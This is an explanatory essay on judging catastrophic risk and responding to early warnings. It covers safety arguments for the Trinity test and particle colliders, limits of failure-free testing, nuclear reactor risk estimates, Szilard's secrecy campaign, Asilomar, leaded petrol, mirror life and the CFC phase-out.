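- *Every argument might be flawed, so nobody can ever show that anything is safe.* A second, independent argument can shrink the doubt until it is small enough for the stakes.
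- *The method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world.* Nobody knows of any way it could, and refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.
- *The formula applies to its own inventors, who may be wrong too.* They agree. But even someone 90% sure that they are wrong should put the chance in the example at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

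The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it, yet the result depends on it. A value of one in a thousand raises the reported risk a thousandfold, while one in a billion leaves it unchanged. A safety argument can also contain a mistake without the danger being real. Konopinski's radiation formula could have been wrong by a factor of two, and air would still not have been flammable.

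The formula shows that a report can't justify a figure like one in a billion unless somebody also explains why a mistake in the report would probably be harmless. It can't measure how dangerous something is. People should demand a fuller explanation when the possible loss is larger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) states the principle that a worse disaster has to be more improbable before anyone can safely ignore it.

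### Independent arguments and particle colliders

Suppose two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. But if both rest on an assumption that has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in ten thousand. Adding more arguments that rest on the same assumption can't reduce the chance that they all fail below one in ten thousand.

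LA-602 contains two arguments that are close to independent. The comparison of energy gained and lost applies to a heated region of any size, and the argument about size does not require the smallest safety factor to be exactly 1.6. But the two arguments share much of their physics, and the same few people worked on both.

Particle colliders are a later and better-documented case. These machines smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and some people have feared that a collision could create a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would destroy the Earth. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at far higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

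This argument is good, but it had a gap. Cosmic rays hit matter that is standing still, so whatever they create flies off at high speed, while two colliding beams can leave something slow enough for the Earth to capture. In 1999 physicists accounted for this and put the risk from strange matter at a new American collider, the RHIC, below two in a billion per year. Their calculation had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mistake, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the risk they reported.

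The collider's safety argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, any observers would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The mistake turned out to be harmless, which fits both halves of the formula, since expert safety arguments can be flawed without the danger being real.

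*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a similar case involving black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction at CERN, near Geneva, might do so. CERN responded in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once. When a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it the next year, CERN commissioned new work, which led to different arguments in 2008.

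Johnson, a law professor, suggests that the conclusion may have come before the arguments for it. All five members of CERN's safety group belonged to its theory division, and one CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". The changes in argument could also be ordinary science, in which people replace bad arguments with better ones. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, because nearly everyone with the expertise to judge had some connection to the experiment.

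The 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano improved on earlier work by giving three arguments, the second and third of which apply if the earlier ones fail. Any black holes a collider made should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have captured similar ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they neither evaporate nor keep a charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

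Ord and colleagues thought even this safety argument fell short. If society would accept a thousand expected deaths from the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of it destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was. This criticism seems too harsh for an argument with three layers, since a flaw in one would leave the other two intact. But it was reasonable to ask for such a reason, and someone should have given one before the collider was turned on.

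### What failure-free tests can show

Most technologies, unlike the atomic bomb, can fail in a test without ending the world. People can therefore rely less on theory and test them repeatedly, but they still have to work out how much a series of tests without failures proves.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about:

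3/n

A manufacturer who uses a pressure cooker 300 times without a failure has shown that it fails in fewer than about one use in 100. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of getting through all 300 uses without a failure would be less than one in twenty.

Baum counts 2,054 nuclear test explosions after Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, none of which ignited the atmosphere. By this rule, they show only that the chance per explosion is below about 1 in 700. Even that overstates the evidence, because nobody would have been left to record a failure. Physicists are far more confident than the tests alone would justify because they understand why nuclear explosions don't ignite the air, and the tests add little to that confidence.

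The space shuttle shows how a short safety record can mislead. Before the *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, all 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. Price notes that NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was little help in choosing between the two estimates. Over the whole program, two of 135 flights ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

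Aviation regulators require that the most critical parts of an airliner fail catastrophically no more than about once per billion hours of flight. To show this by testing, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine would take about 340,000 years to run that long, and ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. If the test reveals a fault and engineers fix it, they have a different machine and, strictly speaking, must start the test again.

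Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to computer programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a way around the problem: having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If each of two programs fails once in 30,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing for 30,000 hours is feasible, but someone must also show that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argued that this would take as much testing as the original problem.

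Errors made by people working separately may not be independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard, and different people get those parts wrong. Physicists checking each other's safety arguments could also make the same mistakes.

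Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone who began with no opinion about a system's failure rate should expect after it had run for t hours without failing. On one common way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another s hours is:

t/(t + s)

If its record is the only evidence, a system that has worked for a year has only an even chance of working for another. Someone could conclude from a year of testing that the system will fail less than once in a billion hours only if they already believed it was nearly that reliable. Other evidence can help, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

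Neither paper shows that such programs are dangerous. A program might well run for a billion hours without failing, but nobody can demonstrate this beforehand. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by reducing how reliable each part must be, for instance by adding a simple mechanical backup so that the software no longer has to be nearly perfect.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the record since

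Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty and tried to calculate a reactor's risk from its parts. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, published the *Reactor Safety Study* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It focused mainly on *core melts*, in which a reactor loses its cooling and the fuel overheats and melts.

The team began with things that might go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and traced which safety systems would then have to work. It used the failure records of pumps, valves and other components to estimate how often each system would fail, then multiplied the probabilities along each path to a core melt and added the results. With invented numbers, if a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail one time in 200, that path leads to a core melt once in 200,000 years. The total was about one core melt per 20,000 *reactor-years*.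 A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

No one could have shown by testing before first use that the chance of a core melt was as low as 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, and the world's power reactors have so far run for a little over 20,000.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but concluded that the study had understated the estimate's uncertainty. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

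Five large power reactors have now suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. How this compares with the study depends on what one counts:

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years (rounded) | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
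| Accidents with a core melt, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents with a core melt, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The first row exaggerates the study's error because its last column treats the three melts at Fukushima as independent. All three happened because the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators. It is fairer to count accidents than melts. There were three accidents where the study implied one, which suggests that it underestimated the risk but does not prove it.

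The denominator is just as debatable. Rasmussen's team examined two American plants, at Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to about a hundred similar reactors. The Chernobyl reactor had a very different design, with faults the American ones did not share, so its explosion is weak evidence about the study's accuracy. Operators also improved training and equipment after each of the three accidents, so an average over seventy years may overstate today's risk.

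Other choices would make the record look worse. The count of five leaves out smaller melts, such as those at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including those three would make the worldwide rate about 1 in 2,500. It is reasonable to exclude Chernobyl because of its design, but people could find something unusual about every reactor that has melted. The Fukushima reactors are harder to exclude than Chernobyl because they belonged to the same family of American designs as Peach Bottom.

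On any of these counts, the observed rate is about three to eight times the estimate. That isn't bad for a first attempt at calculating something so rare, and the worldwide figures aren't quite what the study set out to predict. The error is also much smaller than the thousandfold correction in Ord and colleagues' example, partly because one in 20,000 is a far less ambitious claim than one in a billion. But nobody knew in 1975 that the estimate was this close, and they could tell only after three accidents had happened.

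## Dangers foreseen before the technology spread

Rasmussen's team could at least study existing reactors. Someone who warns about a technology before anyone has built it has less evidence, and the warning is easy to dismiss as guesswork. Early warnings about the atomic bomb, gene splicing, lead in petrol and mirror-image bacteria rested on very different evidence and drew very different responses.

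### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

Szilard began trying to control the nuclear chain reaction within a year of thinking of it. In June 1934 he applied for a British patent, which he wanted the government to keep secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he wrote that the process might lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". He also suggested that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*).

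Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind. In the main example in his patent, which the historian Alex Wellerstein examines on his blog, Restricted Data, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the reaction could not have grown as a bomb requires. It also relied on neutrons bound together in pairs, which nobody had observed. Szilard knew of no element that would work. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time to treat him as something of a crank.

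The discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction plausible. When the news reached New York in January 1939, Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

By mid-March their group at Columbia University had found that each fission released about two neutrons, just enough to make a chain reaction conceivable. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy. Fermi gave way to the majority, so they asked a journal to hold back the group's papers. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington also agreed to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was the main holdout.

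In early April, Joliot refused to join the secrecy agreement. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would comply, and needed discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. He had also seen a news report suggesting that the Washington laboratory had already announced the crucial result. That laboratory had found delayed neutrons, which make reactors controllable but are too few to sustain a chain reaction. On April 22 his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

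Szilard kept trying and had more success in 1940, when he persuaded a senior colleague to make Fermi withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite reactors, and never obtained enough of the heavy hydrogen they used instead. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In June 1940, after a journal published research on a step toward making plutonium, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen American papers on fission. Physicists ran it without government help.

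Szilard is better known for a letter he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The usual account, given in Physics World, is that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014, Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come any later without it. In his account, the letter led to a small committee that funded experiments, and by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. British scientists then worked out that the United States might not find it very hard. The committee's chairman failed to pass on their report, so a British visitor persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research and then took over the work.

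Katja Grace, who conducted the interview, wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of AI. *New report* (Bensinger 2015) summarizes the study's conclusions. The patent did not keep the idea secret in any useful way or interest the military. The secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

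On this evidence, Szilard did little to either prevent or hasten the bomb. He had mainly wanted to keep Germany from getting it first, and by 1945 that danger had passed. He then organized a petition, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, arguing that atomic attacks on Japan "could not be justified" at least until Japan knew the peace terms and had a chance to surrender. He also worked on the *Franck Report* (1945), in which scientists from the Chicago laboratory foresaw a nuclear arms race and called for an international agreement to prevent one. By then the scientists understood the physics very well but no longer controlled the technology. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

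### Recombinant DNA

Thirty years later, biologists had more control over their own dangerous experiments. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. DNA that combines material from different organisms is called *recombinant*. SV40 caused tumors in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) dates the first alarm to that summer, when Mertz described the plan at a workshop in New York State. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object.

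Berg postponed the experiment although the evidence of danger was mixed. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells, but manufacturers had accidentally contaminated polio vaccine with it in the 1950s, and the available records on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates.

In 1973 two other Californian scientists, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, found a much easier way to combine DNA from different organisms. Biologists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) concludes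 that everyone seems to have complied.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments that had been paused. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as excited about making drugs such as insulin but terrified of accidentally creating diseases. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a quarrelsome meeting. The biologists lacked the knowledge to judge many of the risks, and they had stopped the experiments that could supply it. On the third evening, lawyers explained how people might sue them. The organizers stayed up all night writing a statement, and at noon the next day only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped call for the pause.

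The statement matched precautions to the estimated danger. Grace counts four levels, plus a class of experiments too risky to do. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear lab coats and could not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The next level also banned sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, a common practice at the time even with viruses. At the highest level, researchers needed airlocks, showers, and air pressure low enough to keep air from flowing out of the laboratory. The biologists also proposed *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in June 1976.

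No epidemic followed, either because the precautions worked or because the danger was small to begin with. Later events favor the second explanation. The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on this research. If the rules had been containing a serious danger, relaxing them should have exposed it. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed, so they provided less protection than planned, yet no disaster followed. This isn't quite a fair test, because the NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety came in, but it's hard to see how the precautions could be the main reason no epidemic occurred.

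Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a microbe escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and safety rules halve the rate. If the microbe causes stomach aches, the rules halve the number of stomach aches, but if it destroys civilization, they only delay that destruction by about a month.

The pause may still have been justified, since a small chance of an epidemic can warrant a delay of several months. Experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better in 1975. MIRI credits the conference with improving laboratory practice and perhaps with sparing scientists government regulation, though it is debatable whether avoiding regulation was good. The organizers left out biological weapons, so the meeting dealt mainly with accidents in experiments that the participants wanted to do.

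### How comparable these cases are

Grace chose Szilard and Asilomar to test a specific argument for pessimism. Critics had suggested that early work on AI safety has a combination of features that successful precautions rarely have. Grace's project, AI Impacts, therefore looked for past efforts that share them. Such a group of cases is called a *reference class*, meaning the set of past cases to which people compare a new one when predicting its outcome. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* lists six features, and Grace's findings allow a rough comparison:

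| Feature | Szilard's patent | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Fairly | Partly; harmful microbes were familiar |
| Leading scientists are not very concerned | Yes, until 1939 | No; they led the effort |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The response is useful only against this danger | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes |
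| Action starts at least 15 years ahead | Perhaps; the bomb came after 11 | No; the experiments were imminent |

The patent fits the description better than Asilomar does, and it accomplished almost nothing. Asilomar achieved its immediate aims, but the leaders of the field wanted the precautions themselves and were stopping their own experiments. This gives the pessimists some support, though two cases are far too few to show how often such efforts fail. Good matches are hard to find. AI Impacts also considers *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, but can't tell whether he meant it as an attempt to prevent them.

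### Leaded petrol

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped car engines from *knocking*, a problem in which some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. In 1922 a scientist in the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts might seriously threaten public health. When the surgeon general asked about this, Midgley admitted that nobody had done any experiments, but predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

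In October 1924, five workers who made the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died, and about 35 others fell ill, some of them with hallucinations. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the surgeon general held a one-day hearing in Washington on May 20, 1925.

The hearing concerned two dangers. The first was that the concentrated additive could kill a factory worker within days. Nobody could deny this, and the industry promised to make its factories safer and largely did. The second was the fine lead dust that cars would spread through the streets for decades. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, predicted that poisoning from the dust would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard, who represented the manufacturer,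 called the additive a gift of God and argued against giving it up because of mere fears.

A committee then examined 252 Ohio men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926, after only about seven months, it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and urged the government to pay for further research. The government did not fund it, and sales resumed.

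For the next forty years, most American research on the subject came from a laboratory in Cincinnati run by Robert Kehoe. Its funders were General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive and also employed Kehoe as its medical adviser. He held that everyone naturally carries some lead, that it does no harm below a certain level, and that critics had to prove otherwise. To show that lead in the body was natural, he tested people in a remote Mexican village. They had lead in their bodies, but they also ate from lead-glazed pottery.

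Hardly anyone outside the industry had the money or the data to provide the proof Kehoe demanded. The geochemist Clair Patterson made the first serious challenge. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he had found that lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that schoolchildren with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with little.

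By then the United States had already started to remove lead from petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from 1975 on to clean their exhaust. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, although manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during those years. Other countries took much longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, and some small aircraft still use it.

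Szilard's critics could point out that nobody knew of a suitable reaction. The makers of leaded petrol had no such excuse, because lead was a familiar poison. The open question was how much harm a small dose would do over many years, and independent research could have settled it decades earlier. Henderson also foresaw *entrenchment*, the growth of industries, habits and interests that make a technology hard to change. By the time the evidence of harm was strong, millions of cars needed leaded fuel.

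### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each molecule. *Mirror life* would be organisms built from the opposite forms. None exists, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think it is more than ten years away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Some of them had hoped to make such organisms themselves. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defenses. It might also spread because natural predators couldn't attack it. It might instead starve, since many nutrients would have the wrong shape for it, but The Biologist's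 *Danger in the mirror* explains that a lack of predators might make up for the shortage of food.

All of this is inference from how ordinary organisms work, because the only decisive test would be the disaster itself. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, therefore write that mirror bacteria "might" evade immune systems. The evidence is still much better than Szilard's was in 1934, because biologists have studied immune systems for more than a century, and Szilard's idea depended on a reaction that nobody had ever seen.

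The response has been unusually quick. The scientists set up a fund to organize further discussion, and meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. At the fund's request, the US National Academies held a workshop, whose proceedings appeared as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect it.

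The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including the creation of mirror organisms. Stopping such work at all American institutions would take new legislation, according to a footnote. For now, the government only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight. The policy generally allows purely computational research, and federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed rules.

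RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working with other scientific powers, especially China, and calls secrecy unworkable and destabilizing. Szilard wanted secrecy because he feared that one particular enemy would get a weapon first. A mirror bacterium, however, could endanger everyone, including the country that made it, so rivals have a reason to cooperate.

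The ban is also easier to keep because nobody has to give up much yet. The scientists who issued the warning believe that no one is currently trying to make mirror bacteria, and no company sells a product that depends on them. The ban will be harder to keep if the work becomes cheap or someone finds a way to profit from it. If no mirror organism ever appears, people could argue, as they do about Asilomar, over whether the precautions were necessary.

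### How often early warnings are false alarms

Anyone deciding whether to heed a new warning needs to know how often past warnings were wrong. The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of cases. In the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards traced when the first warnings came and what people did about them. The second, from 2013, added mercury, tobacco smoke and leaded petrol, and Needleman helped write the chapter on leaded petrol. The 2013 collection's closing chapter partly blames late action on the short-term outlook of politics and finance.

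These collections are good evidence that people have often ignored sound warnings, but they can't show that most warnings are sound. Suppose scientists raise 500 alarms. A book about 14 correct ones would look the same whether 50 or 450 of the 500 had been right. The agency acknowledged that the first volume had left out *false positives*, cases where governments acted on a warning and the action later proved unnecessary.

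Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill this gap in the European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and judged that only four, about 5%, really were. These were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu in the United States, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, fears about the safety of irradiated food, and the response to a disease of American corn. The Nature Institute, which gives the same totals, quotes the conclusion that fear of false positives is "misplaced".

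That conclusion goes too far. Hansen and Tickner agreed that four of the 88 alleged false alarms were false, which shows that critics of regulation often chose bad examples. The share of all warnings that were false is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of warnings.

The sorting also made false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner excluded some of the 88 cases because the dangers were real, but they also excluded those where scientists still disagreed and those where governments had never regulated anything. A warning that everyone rightly ignored therefore couldn't count as a false positive, nor could one still in dispute. Disputes can last a very long time because no number of studies can prove that a risk is exactly zero. Recombinant DNA isn't among the four false positives, although it seems to fit the definition fairly well.

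How much false alarms matter also depends on the harm they do. The pause before Asilomar delayed some experiments by several months, while leaded petrol exposed several generations to a poison. A government could reasonably accept many false alarms like Asilomar to avoid one mistake like leaded petrol, but some precautions are far more disruptive than a short pause.

### From warning to action

The delays had different causes, even where the warning was correct:

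| Danger | Early warning | Effective action | What explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | 1934–36: Szilard's secret patent | June 1940: American physicists begin screening papers on fission | No known mechanism until 1939, then scientific custom and distrust between laboratories |
| A nuclear arms race | June 1945: the *Franck Report* | None before the Soviet test in 1949 | The decision had passed from scientists to rival governments |
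| Recombinant DNA | Summer 1971: objections to the SV40 experiment | July 1974: a voluntary worldwide pause | The technique became easy only in 1973; the field's leaders then acted within about a year |
| Lead from car exhausts | 1922: a Public Health Service scientist | From 1975 in the United States; 2021 worldwide | Slow and invisible harm, industry control of research, and cars that needed the fuel |
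| Mirror life | December 2024: the article in *Science* | Partial: the US funding ban of July 2026 | A short gap so far, since nobody had to abandon a product or a current project |

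## Dangers discovered after wide use

With many products, unlike mirror life, people discovered the danger only after millions had started using them. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is the usual course of events. The *Collingridge dilemma* has two premises and a conclusion:

1. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do.
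2. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive.
3. So people can't control a technology well, either early or late.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Knowledge and entrenchment both build up gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still afford to. The length of that period depends on how soon the harm appears and how fast use grows. If use doubles every d years and the harm appears L years after use, the share of all use so far that has had time to show its harm is:

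2^(−L/d)

Suppose sales of a product double every five years, and the product makes people ill twenty years after they buy it. At any point, only about 6% (1/16) of the illness from past sales has appeared. Even if sales stopped then, the other 94% would still be to come.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that are easy to correct. A mistake should come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to undo. For example, a town that needs more electricity could spend ten years building one huge power station, or it could build several small ones in turn. If the design is bad, the town will find out sooner and waste less money if it builds the small ones. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* associates his work with incrementalism, the policy of moving in small steps.

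This is good advice when mistakes show up quickly. Hairspray seems about as easy to correct as any product, but in the 1960s nobody knew it needed correcting.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead in petrol, led a small team that found a replacement. *Chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, don't burn and are barely poisonous. Midgley demonstrated both properties to a meeting of chemists in 1930 by breathing in some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

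The British chemist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they presented "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, worked out where the gases would end up. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone:

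Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged and able to react again, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they were so stable, but that stability also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere and damage the ozone layer.

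The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because it saw no market for them. In 1985 three British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. Molina and Rowland had been right that the chemicals destroy ozone, but neither they nor any model had predicted this "ozone hole", the worst effect of CFCs. The models left out reactions on the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere, which make chlorine destroy ozone much faster.

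Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before scientists had published the measurements that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine. At first the treaty only required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010.

Governments were able to control CFCs after they were in wide use partly because few companies made them. Governments could regulate a small number of factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes also helped. Spray cans could use butane or a simple pump, and the chemical companies that lost their CFC business could sell the replacements. But the substitutes for refrigerators were not ready in 1987. DuPont had resumed its research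 on substitutes only the year before, when regulation began to look likely, and the treaty then guaranteed a market for them.

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. In November 2026 they agreed on a $695 million fund to help developing countries comply over the next three years.

The ozone layer will take much longer to recover. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, but the chlorine has to clear first, and CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the air for about 100 years on average. Fifty years after the last release, about 61% of the gas would still be there. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) co-sponsors a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 assessment, the latest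 published in full, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the US oceans and weather agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and still expects recovery later this century. The hole would have been even larger if the air had contained as much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

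Another mistake was in the treaty itself, which exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. Emissions are therefore about nineteen times what they would have been if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% had escaped. If they continue, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

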